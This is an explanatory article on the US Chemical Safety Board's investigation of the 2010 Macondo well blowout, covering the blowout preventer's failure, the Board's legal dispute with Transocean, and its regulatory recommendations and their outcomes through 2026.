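# The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Macondo blowout

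## What did the Chemical Safety Board investigate, and why did it report after everyone else?

The Macondo blowout was an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana, on 20 April 2010. It destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and began what was then the largest offshore drilling spill. Nearly all the major inquiries had published their reports by the end of 2011. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, published the first half of its report in June 2014 and the second half in April 2016.

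### The accident

BP, the well's operator, held most of the lease, designed the well and decided how to drill and close it. Transocean, the drilling contractor, owned the rig, employed most of the 126 people on board and carried out BP's plan. By April 2010 they had found oil and gas in commercial quantities, and the crew was plugging the well, a step the industry calls temporary abandonment, so that the rig could leave and a production facility could come later.

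The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains what went wrong in its executive summary. Cement at the bottom of the well did not seal off the oil and gas, but BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test and believed that it had. The crew then removed the heavy drilling mud that had been holding the oil and gas down, and for almost an hour oil and gas flowed into the well without anyone noticing. When they burst onto the rig, the crew closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, but a great deal of gas was already above it, and this gas exploded. An automatic backup in the blowout preventer then probably activated, but it too failed to seal the well.

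Eleven men died and 17 other people suffered serious injuries. The rig sank two days later, and the well flowed for 87 days. The 17 are the people who went straight to hospital, but Transocean still had 63 injury claims pending in the courts at the end of 2014. The usual spill figure of about 4 million barrels comes from a 2015 federal court ruling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) put the spill at about 5 million barrels and noted that estimates submitted to the court ranged from 3.2 to 5 million.

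### What holds back a well

Oil and gas deep in the rock are under pressure, partly from the weight of rock and water above them, and a well gives them a way out. During drilling, the main barrier is mud, a dense fluid that fills the hole and the riser, the large pipe running from the wellhead up to the rig. Nothing flows in as long as the pressure of the mud is higher than the pressure of the oil and gas. But mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains into it, which lowers the column of mud and can let the well start to flow. Drillers therefore keep the mud's weight between two limits, usually at least half a pound per gallon below the upper one. Near the bottom of Macondo, the gap between the limits had become so narrow that BP stopped at 18,360 feet, short of the planned 19,650.

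The crew then lines the hole with steel casing and pumps cement around it and into the bottom. The cement should set and shut out the oil and gas, but it often doesn't. In a 2007 study, the Minerals Management Service, the federal offshore regulator at the time, found that cementing was the most common contributing factor in blowouts between 1992 and 2006. A negative pressure test is therefore valuable. The crew lowers the pressure in the well to see whether the seals hold. US rules did not then require this test, though BP's plan included it.

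The last piece of equipment is the blowout preventer (BOP). The Deepwater Horizon's was nearly 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons. Some of its parts close around the drillpipe, and one, the blind shear ram, is designed to cut through the pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The BOP stays open during normal operations, so it can help control a kick, an unplanned flow into the well, only if the crew notices the kick and closes the BOP in time, or if an emergency system closes it later.

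BP planned to set a second cement plug near the top of the well. It had permission to set the plug in seawater about 3,000 feet below the seabed, three times the normal maximum depth. The crew therefore had to replace mud with much lighter seawater down to 8,367 feet before the plug was in place. During that interval, the open blowout preventer was the only physical defence left. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no explicit risk assessment of the final procedure.

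### Terms the Board relies on

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and large releases, such as an offshore blowout, while personal safety concerns slips, falls and similar injuries. A Transocean worker told investigators, for instance, that a colleague had written him up for entering part of the rig without safety glasses. The difference matters because people on deck can see a missing pair of glasses but not a flat battery in a blowout preventer nearly a mile below.

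A barrier is anything that prevents a major accident or limits its harm. In the third volume of *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board insists that barriers include human tasks and organisational practices as well as hardware, so a driller watching for a kick is a barrier just as the cement is. The Board also uses a term from British offshore law, "safety-critical element", for a barrier whose failure could cause or contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The blowout preventer meets both parts of that definition.

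Companies track safety with two kinds of indicator. Lagging indicators, such as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked on a rig, count harm or failures after they happen. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue tests on a blowout preventer, measure the condition of the safety barriers beforehand.

### Why Congress turned to the Board

Congress created the CSB in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The CSB can issue subpoenas, determine the causes of accidents and make recommendations, but it cannot issue fines, citations or regulations.

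On 8 June 2010 Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and one of its subcommittees, asked the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to investigate the Macondo blowout. The Board had already investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and the two congressmen thought this put it "in a unique position" to examine BP's safety culture. Most CSB investigations start within two days of an accident, but this one started in June or July (the Board has given both months), when other inquiries were well under way. In the spring of 2012 the trade magazine ISHN reported the Board's forecast in *CSB's Macondo explosion investigation will finish in early 2013*, but the investigation took three years longer than that.

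### The fight with Transocean

Transocean, which had more witnesses on the rig than any other company, denied that the Board had authority to investigate. Between November 2010 and April 2011 the Board issued it five subpoenas, whose demands included everything Transocean's internal investigators had collected. In October 2011 the company told government lawyers it would not comply, and the United States went to court on the Board's behalf.

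The case depended on two phrases in the Clean Air Act, which allows the Board to investigate an accidental release into the air from a "stationary source" but not "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". Transocean argued that the Deepwater Horizon was a vessel, and therefore not stationary, and that Macondo was a marine oil spill.

In March 2013 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013), ruled for the Board. Judge Lee Rosenthal reasoned that the Board was investigating the gas and the explosion, which happened about two days before the riser collapsed and oil began pouring into the sea. The NTSB had no authority over this accident because the site lay far outside US territorial waters, the rig sailed under the flag of the Marshall Islands,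 and it was drilling at the time, not transporting anything. If the CSB could not investigate such a spill either, there would be a gap in the system Congress had set up.

Transocean appealed and asked to withhold its documents until the appeal was decided. The appeals court refused that request in July 2013, as ISHN reported in *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013). In September 2014 the same court upheld Rosenthal's ruling by two votes to one. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, Judge Reavley (2014) wrote for the majority that the Act's own definition of a stationary source covers "stationary activities" as well as buildings and equipment. The rig had been over the well for about two months, connected to the seabed, and the purpose of its thrusters was to keep it there.

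The majority had more trouble with the comma in "spills, which". Under ordinary grammar, it makes the clause a ban on investigating any marine oil spill, and Reavley conceded that the judges might have read it that way if the sentence had stood alone. They read "which" as "that" because Congress had plainly used it that way twice in the previous sentence. Judge Edith Jones dissented, writing that calling a vessel a stationary source was "like holding a pig is a pony". She argued that a rig held in place by thrusters is always in motion, like a hovering helicopter. She also pointed out that the Board had never before tried to investigate in connection with an offshore oil spill.

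Jones's reading fits ordinary English better. The majority's strongest argument is the statutory definition, since drilling at a fixed point for two months is hard to describe as anything but a stationary activity. The ruling left other parts of the definition unsettled, such as whether the whole installation was under one company's control, because Transocean raised them too late for the judges to consider.

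### The equipment tests and the money

The Board also lost its place at half of the tests on the blowout preventer because of the uncertainty over jurisdiction. A government contractor, Det Norske Veritas, examined the device at a NASA site near New Orleans from November 2010 to March 2011. The Board had a seat on the group that approved the test procedures, and its engineering consultants attended almost all of this examination, as they recount in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014).

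The Board and the offshore regulator were on poor terms. The Hindu reported that in December 2010 the Board demanded a halt to testing until representatives of Cameron, which made the device, and Transocean, which maintained it, were removed from the process. Two months later Michael Bromwich, the head of the regulator, accused the Board of holding up a test by refusing to let Cameron's staff perform it under government supervision. *Ousted agency chief avoided, irked Obama admin officials* (Pearson, 2015) published angry emails from the dispute. Rafael Moure-Eraso, the Board's chairman at the time, defended its stance as necessary to the integrity of the tests. The emails describe several days spent on a plan to use NASA technicians instead, a delay too short to explain much of a six-year investigation.

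BP then asked for a second round of tests. A federal judge agreed but excluded everyone who was not a party to the oil spill litigation, including the CSB. Justice Department lawyers decided not to assert the Board's jurisdiction in court because they were unsure it had any, as Dlouhy reported in *Probe leaves questions about blowout preventer* (2011). The Board later obtained the documents, photographs and videos from this second phase, but it had no say in the testing and could not run its own follow-up tests on the original equipment.

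Congress gave the Board no extra money for what became the largest investigation in its history, so the Board had to carry it out with its normal budget and staff.

These explanations are the Board's own. They account well for the wait until 2014 but less well for the next two years, since Transocean had begun handing over its records in 2013. Moure-Eraso resigned in 2015 under pressure from the White House, after lawmakers of both parties had called for his removal. The upheaval may have slowed the last two volumes, though Pearson did not link the two.

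### What the Board had that others lacked

BP published its account in September 2010, and the National Commission, the presidential inquiry, followed in January 2011. Transocean, the Interior Department and the National Academy of Engineering reported later that year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted in 2016 that the major investigators other than Transocean had either published before testing of the blowout preventer was complete or lacked the full results. Its staff had made the same claim without excepting Transocean in the 2014 press release *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*. The missing results mattered because the final phase of testing revealed faults in the device that predated its installation on the well.

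From 2013 the Board could also use Transocean's own records, as well as documents and depositions from the federal litigation, which showed how BP and Transocean had divided, or failed to divide, responsibility for safety. The delay gave the Board more evidence. In 2012 it had examined tens of thousands of documents from over 15 companies and parties, and by 2016 it had collected almost a million from 24.

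The last addition was testimony at a 2016 trial from rig personnel who had earlier invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Their testimony related to the crew's decisions before the blowout, which the other inquiries had been unable to question them about. However, they were recalling events from six years earlier, and their testimony came too late for the two volumes already published.

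The Board released Volumes 1 and 2 on 5 June 2014. Volume 1 covers the events of the accident and the basics of deepwater drilling. Volume 2 covers the failure of the blowout preventer and how companies and regulators should manage safety-critical equipment. Volumes 3 and 4 followed as drafts on 13 April 2016, ahead of a vote by the Board's members. Volume 3 examines the crew's decisions and the companies' safety measures, risk management, boards of directors and culture. Volume 4 examines the offshore regulator, compares the US system with those of other countries, and argues that the reforms made after Macondo did not go far enough.

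## Why did the blowout preventer fail to seal the well?

The blowout preventer sealed the well for a few minutes. At about 9:47 p.m. the crew closed a pipe ram, a part that seals the space around the drillpipe without cutting it, and the flow stopped. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the blind shear ram then undid this seal by puncturing the drillpipe, which had bent to one side, and jamming before it fully closed. The Board's inquiry was the first to conclude that the pipe had bent because of the pressure that built up when the crew sealed the well.

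### The sequence on the night

The blowout preventer had two annular preventers at the top, thick rubber rings that can close around almost anything in the hole or close completely when it is empty. The blind shear ram was below them, followed by a casing shear ram, which cuts thicker pipe but cannot seal, and three pipe rams. The lowest pipe ram was upside down, which saves time in pressure tests but made it useless against a blowout.

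The crew noticed the kick only after oil and gas had entered the riser. At about 9:43 p.m. they closed the upper annular preventer, the usual first step, but it leaked. If it had sealed, pressure in the drillpipe should have climbed past 5,000 pounds per square inch, but it wavered between 400 and 1,800. Engineering Services, which analysed the device for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, calculated that about 35 barrels a minute were flowing through the rubber ring as it closed. In the experience of the firm's engineer, crews usually shut in kicks of less than 10 barrels a minute. The flow probably eroded the rubber.

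Four minutes later the crew closed the middle pipe ram, and this time the pressure rose sharply. A pipe ram closes faster than an annular preventer, so the flow has less time to wear away the rubber. But the gas already in the riser kept expanding as it rose, and the first explosions came at about 9:49.

A few minutes later, a crew member on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well. Nothing happened, probably because the explosions had cut the cable. The remaining defence was the deadman system, an automatic backup that closes the blind shear ram when three things are lost: power and communication from the rig, communication between the blowout preventer's two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The explosions and fire probably met all three conditions by 9:58.

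When the blind shear ram closed, the pipe was about 1.2 inches from the wall of the blowout preventer. Part of the pipe lay outside the cutting blades and wedged the two halves of the ram apart. The system could deliver 4,000 psi of hydraulic pressure, but in Engineering Services' computer model, even 5,480 psi was not enough to seal the well around a pipe in that position.

### Two wiring faults and a dead battery

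This account assumes the deadman system worked, which is surprising given the state of its wiring. The blue and yellow control pods each held two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to close the blind shear ram alone. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and the two in each pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves. In each pod, the valve for the ram had two wire coils, one for each computer. Current through either coil creates a magnetic field that lifts a plunger and lets hydraulic fluid through.

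Several wires in the blue pod were missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. The Board believes that these faults produced a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. Once the crew armed the deadman system, the pod therefore began running on its 27-volt battery while it monitored the hydraulic pressure. The battery was flat before the night of the accident. Nobody ran tests to find out how or when the wires got into that condition.

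In the yellow pod, whoever assembled the valve had swapped two of its wires. Each coil still worked alone, but when both had power, their magnetic fields cancelled each other out.

| Coils with power | Correctly wired valve | Yellow pod's valve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| One | Opens | Opens |
| Both | Opens | Stays closed |

The deadman system was designed to power both coils at once, so the yellow pod could close the ram only if one of its computers failed. The Board thinks one computer did fail because its 9-volt battery was dead.

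Investigators needed three rounds of testing and an extra experiment to work out why the blowout preventer failed. In May and July 2010, engineers raised the pods one at a time and found that neither could complete the deadman sequence. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the government's contractor, later ran the sequence three times on the yellow pod at the NASA site. The ram closed each time, but the first time only after a delay. DNV's bench tests also seemed to show the valve opening with both coils powered.

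The second phase of the examination, which the Board could not attend, explained the contradiction. The switches on the test equipment worked the opposite way from what DNV had assumed, so the setting for one coil powered both and vice versa. The corrected results showed that the valve had always opened with one coil powered and, with one exception, had never opened with both powered. Testers also put the yellow pod's 9-volt battery under a realistic load for the first time, and it failed.

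In September 2012 the Board ran its own test on a matching valve, miswired in the same way. The valve stayed shut when the testers powered both coils in pulses, as the deadman system would, but opened when they cut the power to one coil, as if a battery had died. This would explain the delay in DNV's first run, because the valve would have opened only after the little charge left in the battery ran out.

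The same delay also poses a problem for the Board, because the battery still had some charge many months after the accident. The Board answers that cold weakens batteries. This one barely worked at 21°C, and the sea around the pod was near 2°C. According to court testimony, the temperature inside the housing was closer to 16°C, but the Board's consultants calculated that this was still cold enough to matter. That is plausible, but nobody measured the battery on the seabed, and it presumably had more charge in April 2010 than when DNV tested it.

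### How sealing a well can bend the pipe

A pipe can buckle when something pushes on its ends, as a drinking straw does. It can also buckle when the pressure inside is much higher than the pressure outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the wall on the outside of a slight curve is a little longer than the wall on the inside. Internal pressure therefore pushes harder on the longer side and increases the curve. Engineers add the two effects together and call the result effective compression:

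Fs = Fa + PiAi − PoAo

Fs is the effective compression. Fa is the force along the pipe, positive in compression and negative in tension. Pi and Po are the pressures inside and outside the pipe, and Ai and Ao are the areas of the circles formed by its inner and outer surfaces.

Engineering Services calculated this for the moment of the explosion. The drillpipe had an outside diameter of 5.5 inches and an inside diameter of 4.78 inches, which give areas of 23.76 and 17.95 square inches. The pressure was 8,090 psi inside the pipe and about 1,200 psi outside it, and the rig was still pulling the pipe upward with 11,600 pounds of tension at the blowout preventer.

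- Inside: 8,090 × 17.95 ≈ 145,200 pounds
- Outside: 1,200 × 23.76 ≈ 28,500 pounds
- Effective compression: 145,200 − 28,500 − 11,600 ≈ 105,000 pounds

If the upper annular preventer and the middle pipe ram were holding the pipe at points 31 feet apart, it would buckle under a load of about 75,000 pounds. The load was right at that threshold at 9:48, and by this calculation the pipe buckled a minute later, even though the rig was stretching it.

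The pipe rams' seal around the drillpipe created the pressure difference. A pipe ram blocks the space around the drillpipe but leaves the inside of the pipe open to the well, so pressure built up inside. Above the ram, only the fluid in the riser put pressure on the outside of the pipe, and that pressure was falling as gas drove the fluid out. The difference was therefore large at the blind shear ram, which sits just above the pipe rams.

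The order in which a crew closes the parts therefore affects where the pipe buckles. If an annular preventer at the top seals first, high pressure surrounds the pipe all the way through the blowout preventer, and any buckling happens higher up, in the riser. If the crew then switches to a pipe ram, the buckling can spread down across the blind shear ram. Both BP and Transocean recommended this switch in their well control manuals.

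Leaving the annular preventer closed has its own drawback, because the ram must then close against the full pressure of the well. Engineering Services calculated that if the upper annular preventer had sealed at Macondo, the ram would have needed 3,818 psi to cut even a centred pipe. The bottles of pressurised fluid that powered the ram would have been down to about 3,600 psi.

The Board's explanation is much more plausible if the crew closed only the middle pipe ram. If the crew had also closed the upper one, the free stretch of pipe would have been only 27 feet long, and the force needed to buckle it would have risen to about 110,000 pounds, slightly more than the calculated load.

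Investigators found both rams closed, and DNV and Transocean concluded that the crew had closed them. Engineering Services disagreed because of how far the pipe had bent. The pipe had been about 5.5 inches off-centre at the blind shear ram, and the firm's model predicted 5 inches with one ram closed but no more than 3.5 inches with both closed. The firm proposed that seawater pressure pushed the upper ram shut later, after the blowout preventer lost power. The close match with the one-ram prediction is good evidence for the firm's view, but Volume 2 is less definite and leaves open the possibility that the crew closed both.

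### The rival explanations

Investigators broadly accept DNV's finding that the pipe was off-centre, but dispute when and why it moved. In March 2011, DNV proposed that the well pushed the drillpipe upward until a tool joint, the thick threaded end of a section, jammed against the closed annular preventer. Engineering Services replied that this upward force alone was too weak to buckle the pipe at any time before the rig sank. Its own figures do not fully support that. At a flow of 23 barrels a minute, they give an upward force of 76,700 pounds, just over the 75,000 pounds needed to buckle the pipe, although nobody knows how fast the well was flowing by then.

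A second possibility is that the pipe above the blowout preventer fell onto the part below when the burning rig stopped holding it up. This would have required friction in the closed pipe ram to support about 178,000 pounds. Anecdotal estimates from the field are 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The Board asked BP and Cameron for data that could settle the question, but neither supplied any. The Board considers this explanation unlikely but cannot rule it out.

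When BP published its report, the only available tests had shown both pods failing. BP also reported that the lower annular preventer had closed first, because witnesses remembered an indicator light on the control panel, but the recovered device showed that the upper one had. Transocean's *Macondo Well Incident* (2011) included a theory that the blue pod had closed the ram on the night of the blowout and that its battery ran down afterwards. The Board rejects this theory. A Transocean contractor, Stress Engineering Services, had already suggested effective compression in an appendix to that report, but Transocean did not use the idea in its main account.

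The date the ram first closed is also in dispute. On the morning of 22 April, a remotely operated vehicle triggered the autoshear, another emergency system that closes the same ram. Video supports this, and nobody saw the flow change. The ram may have already closed on 20 April, or it may have closed for the first time on 22 April and failed to seal the well.

The date matters because the Board's explanation of the bend requires the ram to have closed while pressure was still trapped in the drillpipe. The drillpipe lost its pressure at the surface within about half an hour of the explosion. If the ram first closed on 22 April, the pipe could still have buckled, but the force of the flow would have caused most of the buckling, much as DNV proposed. The Board's account of the bend therefore depends on its account of the 9-volt battery. The Board also concedes that the miswired valve might have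 opened intermittently with both coils powered, though it has no evidence that this happened.

At least part of the trade press was skeptical of the finding. Marine Technology News noted that other inquiries had attributed the pipe's movement to the explosions. A columnist for Hart Energy asked why the Board called its own explanation a model and everyone else's a theory, and suggested that the uncontrolled flow might have pushed the pipe upward. The columnist admitted to not being an engineer, but the suggestion was close to DNV's position. Engineers already allow for effective compression when they design pipelines, well casing and risers, so the physics is not in doubt, but applying it to drillpipe inside a blowout preventer was new.

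### A ram too weak for most of the drilling

The blind shear ram had another weakness, which played no part in the events of 20 April. The pipe in the blowout preventer that night was 5½ inches across, which the ram could cut if the pipe was centred. But for most of the drilling, from February to early April, the crew had used 6⅝-inch pipe. By the formula that Cameron published in 2008, cutting that pipe with drilling mud in the riser took about 4,400 psi, more than the system's limit of 4,000 psi.

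Cameron's older ratings, in effect when the rig entered service in 2001, listed the ram as strong enough. The ram cut 6⅝-inch pipe once, in 2003, but one success does not show that it could do so reliably. Cameron also sold more efficient blades that would have fitted the ram and were rated for the larger pipe.

At least one senior supervisor on the rig knew about the problem. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram first and then close the blind shear ram over the empty hole. The crew could do this manually or through one setting of the emergency disconnect, but the deadman system could not, because it operated only the blind shear ram. For about two months, an explosion or a broken riser could have left the well open with no reliable automatic way to close it.

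Transocean's manual required a ram that could cut the heaviest pipe on the rig and seal the well in one operation. BP's standard called for a documented risk assessment of any limit on the ram's cutting ability, but the Board found no such assessment from either company.

### How the tests missed the faults

Britain, Norway and Australia require offshore companies to identify their safety-critical elements and set a performance standard for each. The standard should cover what the equipment must do, how reliably it must work and what other systems it depends on. The company then tests the equipment against the standard, and an independent party verifies the results. US rules at the time required none of this for the blowout preventer's emergency systems.

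In a 2003 risk assessment, Transocean called the blowout preventer critical and listed "a component failure" as a hazard, but it did not work out which components mattered most or how to check them.

The crew tested parts of the device every week, but they could meet the rules by testing the blind shear ram with a low-pressure function designed for an empty hole. The deadman system used a separate high-pressure valve, the one with the swapped wires. Neither US rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test that valve's function or the deadman system. West Engineering Services had told the Minerals Management Service in 2003 that "there are no means to verify functionality of the deadman system".

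A test of the whole system might not have revealed the faults, because the ram closes if any one of the four computers works. If the crew had tested everything on deck with fresh batteries, the yellow pod's valve would have stayed shut because both its coils had power, but the blue pod would have closed the ram and the crew would have recorded a pass. The blue pod's battery would then have drained on the seabed. The Board pointed out that a device with the same faults could still pass the whole-system test in the industry standard revised after the accident.

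Cameron's factory test was better because it checked each computer separately, twice. The tester cut the power and communications, waited 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happened, and then cut the hydraulic pressure, after which the sequence had to start within 15 seconds. The tester then repeated the test in reverse, cutting the hydraulic pressure first. The blue pod would have failed this second test. Its bad wiring already gave a false signal of lost power, so it would have started the sequence as soon as the tester cut the hydraulic pressure, before the tester cut the power.

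Checking the computers one at a time would probably have missed the fault in the yellow pod, because the miswired valve still opens when only one coil is powered. Cameron and Transocean both had a test procedure for rebuilt valves that included powering the two coils together, which would have exposed the fault because this valve would have stayed shut. Emails suggest that Transocean's staff rebuilt the valve on the rig, but the Board found no record that anyone tested it. The Board also suggested colour-coded plugs or, better still, a connector that cannot be assembled wrongly.

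Independent verification might have caught the missing tests. In the weeks before the blowout, Transocean paid an outside firm to assess the rig, but this was a one-off inspection of its general condition and did not check safety-critical equipment against a performance standard. The firm's recommendations included applying protective paint, treating corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the annular preventers. The Board acknowledged that regular verification can also fail if the regulator stays out of it and the process becomes one company paying another to say that it is operating safely.

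## What did the Board ask for, and what did regulators and industry do?

The Board wanted US law to require offshore companies to show that they had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonable. It made 16 recommendations and had closed 14 of them by May 2026. But the regulator never adopted the central requirement, and in 2025 the Board stopped asking for it.

### Activities without a target

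Before Macondo, US offshore operators did not need a documented safety management programme for drilling. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade body, had published a voluntary model for one, Recommended Practice 75. In October 2010 the regulator made it compulsory through the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety a year later, extended the rule in 2013 to give workers the authority to stop unsafe work.

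In the fourth volume of its report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that the SEMS rule requires companies to carry out activities but not to show that these activities reduce risk. For example, an operator must identify and manage hazards, but the rule does not say how much it must reduce the risk. The operator must also have a procedure for reviewing changes to its plans, but need not show that the procedure makes an accident less likely.

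BSEE's observations supported this criticism. BP and Transocean had complied by matching their existing policies to the headings in the rule. Other companies wrote their first programme, and many did not use it to manage risk. BSEE seldom inspected these programmes itself and relied on outside auditors.

The rule also left the responsibilities of drilling contractors unclear, although they employ most of the offshore workforce. After Macondo, BSEE began to cite contractors for safety failures, but its authority to hold them to the same standards as operators was in dispute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted each company to be responsible for the risks it controls, so Transocean would have had its own duty to manage the dangers on its rig.

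### As low as reasonably practicable

The Board's alternative was a target that Britain already used: companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it gains. If C is the cost of a measure and B is the value of the harm it would probably prevent, the company must adopt the measure unless

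C > k × B

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, k is 1. Under ALARP it is higher, by an amount that is a matter of judgement. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent $6 million of expected harm. The measure fails ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but if k is 3 the company must adopt it, because $10 million is less than three times $6 million, or $18 million.

In Britain, ALARP also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must justify leaving out a safety measure. US rules call for the "best available and safest technology", but BSEE generally treats compliance with its own regulations as enough. To require more, BSEE must show that the benefits outweigh the costs.

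The number of blind shear rams shows how a fixed rule differs from a risk target. A regulator can require two, an inspector can count them, and no company can argue its way out of the requirement. The federal well control rule of 2016 came close to requiring two blind shear rams. It required two shear rams on a seabed blowout preventer, both able to cut the drillpipe and at least one able to seal the well. The Deepwater Horizon already had two shear rams, but its blind shear ram would have failed the cutting requirement for most of the drilling.

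On the night of the blowout, a second blind shear ram might not have helped. It would probably have closed on the same bent pipe, and it might have depended on the same faulty control pods. Under a risk target, BP and Transocean would have had to look for such shared weaknesses and consider whether better blades or more thorough tests would reduce the risk further. But a company can also write a persuasive case for doing nothing, and the regulator needs engineers good enough to find its flaws. A government can combine the two approaches by requiring at least two rams and also requiring companies to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

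### How other countries regulate offshore drilling

Britain and Norway changed their systems after their own disasters. The Alexander L. Kielland, a Norwegian installation, capsized in 1980, killing 123 of the 212 people on board. Norway then made companies responsible for checking their own compliance and for showing that they managed risk acceptably. Its regulator began issuing "consents" instead of "approvals" so responsibility for safety stayed with the company.

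In Britain, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was to require a safety case, a document in which a company identifies the hazards of an installation and demonstrates that it can control them. This requirement took effect in 1992. Companies had submitted a safety case for every installation by November 1993, and the regulator had accepted them all by November 1995.

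By 2016 Australia and every member of the European Union, which then included Britain, prohibited hazardous work until the regulator had accepted such documents. BSEE issued drilling permits but did not require companies to submit a case that they had reduced major accident risk to ALARP.

Workers on British, Norwegian and Australian installations also elect safety representatives. SEMS does not require this and relies heavily on each worker's authority to stop a job. The Board objected that workers would have to use this authority when time and money pressures were greatest, and that they might be blamed if they did not. Workers also have to know that something is wrong, and the Macondo crew had little reason to stop a job when they believed the well was sealed.

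The countries also measure different things. Norway's regulator publishes an annual study of risk trends that includes how often safety barriers fail their tests. BSEE published counts of deaths, fires, explosions and costly property damage, all lagging indicators.

The Board doubted that BSEE had the staff for a more demanding system. Budget cuts had forced a hiring freeze, and about 35 per cent of its petroleum engineers would be eligible to retire by 2017. Some foreign regulators avoid this problem by charging the industry for their work. BSEE also remained in the Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies and earns revenue from the leases. The Board thought that a safety regulator should be independent of leasing and revenue collection.

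### The recommendations

The Board's executive summary describes 15 recommendations, but Volume 4 contains a sixteenth. The statuses below are from the CSB's website as of May 2026. "Alternative accepted" means the recipient did something different and the Board judged it good enough. The Interior Department passed its recommendations to BSEE.

| Recipient | Number | What the Board asked for | Status |
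|---|---|---|---|
| BSEE | R1 | Make companies identify safety-critical elements, set performance standards and obtain independent verification | Closed 2025, alternative accepted |
| BSEE | R2 | Publish guidance on R1 | Closed 2025, alternative accepted |
| API | R3 | Publish a standard on safety-critical elements | Closed 2025, alternative accepted |
| API | R4 | Require tests of each backup system in a blowout preventer | Closed 2021, done |
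| API | R5 | Refocus Recommended Practice 75 on major accidents | Open |
| Interior | R6 | Publish guidance on human factors, meaning how equipment, procedures and working conditions affect what people do | Withdrawn 2019 |
| Interior | R7 | Publish guidance for company directors | Closed 2017, refused |
| Interior | R8 | Set up a programme to improve safety culture | Closed 2024, done |
| Interior | R11 | Make companies show that major accident risk is ALARP | Closed 2025, alternative accepted |
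| Interior | R12 | Review those documents and inspect preventively | Closed 2025, alternative accepted |
| Interior | R13 | Recruit and train more qualified staff | Closed 2021, alternative accepted |
| Interior | R14 | Collect leading indicators and act on them | Closed 2021, alternative accepted |
| Interior | R15 | Provide for elected worker representatives and protect workers from retaliation | Withdrawn 2017 |
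| Interior | R16 | Make the revised Recommended Practice 75 compulsory | Open |
| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board | R9 | Recommend that companies disclose process safety indicators | Closed 2019, alternative accepted |
| Ocean Energy Safety Institute | R10 | Study the sudden release of gas from risers | Closed 2021, done |

Ten years after the accident, the Board had closed only four recommendations, and only one of those acceptably, according to *After the spill*, an account from the Board's side in The Chemical Engineer. It later closed ten more, including five on 18 June 2025.

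### Reporting leading indicators

The Board intended R14 to give the regulator earlier warning than accident counts could. It asked BSEE to require indicator reports from every responsible company, including drilling contractors, and to add leading indicators on the condition of safety barriers. BSEE and the industry would have to define these indicators so that companies could be compared. Ten overdue tests, for example, are more worrying at a company with two rigs than at one with fifty. The events they counted also had to be frequent enough to reveal a trend.

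BSEE would then use the figures to find problems at particular facilities, at whole companies and across the industry. It would set annual targets, publish the results at least once a year and decide where to send its inspectors. The Board also wanted a company's record of deaths, fires and explosions to count when it applied for a lease or a drilling permit.

In March 2017 BSEE told the Board that it had already met the main objectives. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, which explains the decision to close R14, says BSEE gave a detailed answer only in August 2020. BSEE's main evidence was SafeOCS, a programme that collects safety reports, including near misses that companies and workers report voluntarily and failures of well control equipment that federal rules require operators to report. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics analyses the data, and BSEE uses the results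 to choose which companies, facilities and equipment to inspect. BSEE added that it has no power over leases.

Equipment failure reports are close to what the Board wanted, because a failed valve test gives warning before an accident. But they include only the failures that somebody finds. Nobody had to test the deadman system's miswired valve at Macondo, so SafeOCS would probably have received no report of it, and a count of overdue tests would have missed it too. R14 therefore depended on R1, which would have made companies decide what each critical part had to do and how they would check it.

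Some of the Board's reasons for accepting BSEE's answer are weak. It had asked for annual safety targets but accepted that targeted inspections "in turn" set goals for the industry. It also accepted BSEE's requirement for engineering practices that reduce risk to the "lowest level practicable" as similar to ALARP. The wording is similar, but BSEE does not require companies to submit a document showing that they meet the standard.

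### The well control rule and the industry's standards

The government did much more about equipment. In April 2015 BSEE proposed a rule on blowout preventers and well control, and it issued the final version in 2016 after receiving more than 176 public comments. The rule made all or part of several industry standards compulsory. The Board had criticised the whole-system test in one of them, the fourth edition of API Standard 53, which covers blowout preventers.

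BSEE loosened several of the rule's requirements in 2019 and tightened others in 2023. The 2023 revision requires companies to send data on equipment failures directly to BSEE and to begin investigating a failure within 90 days.

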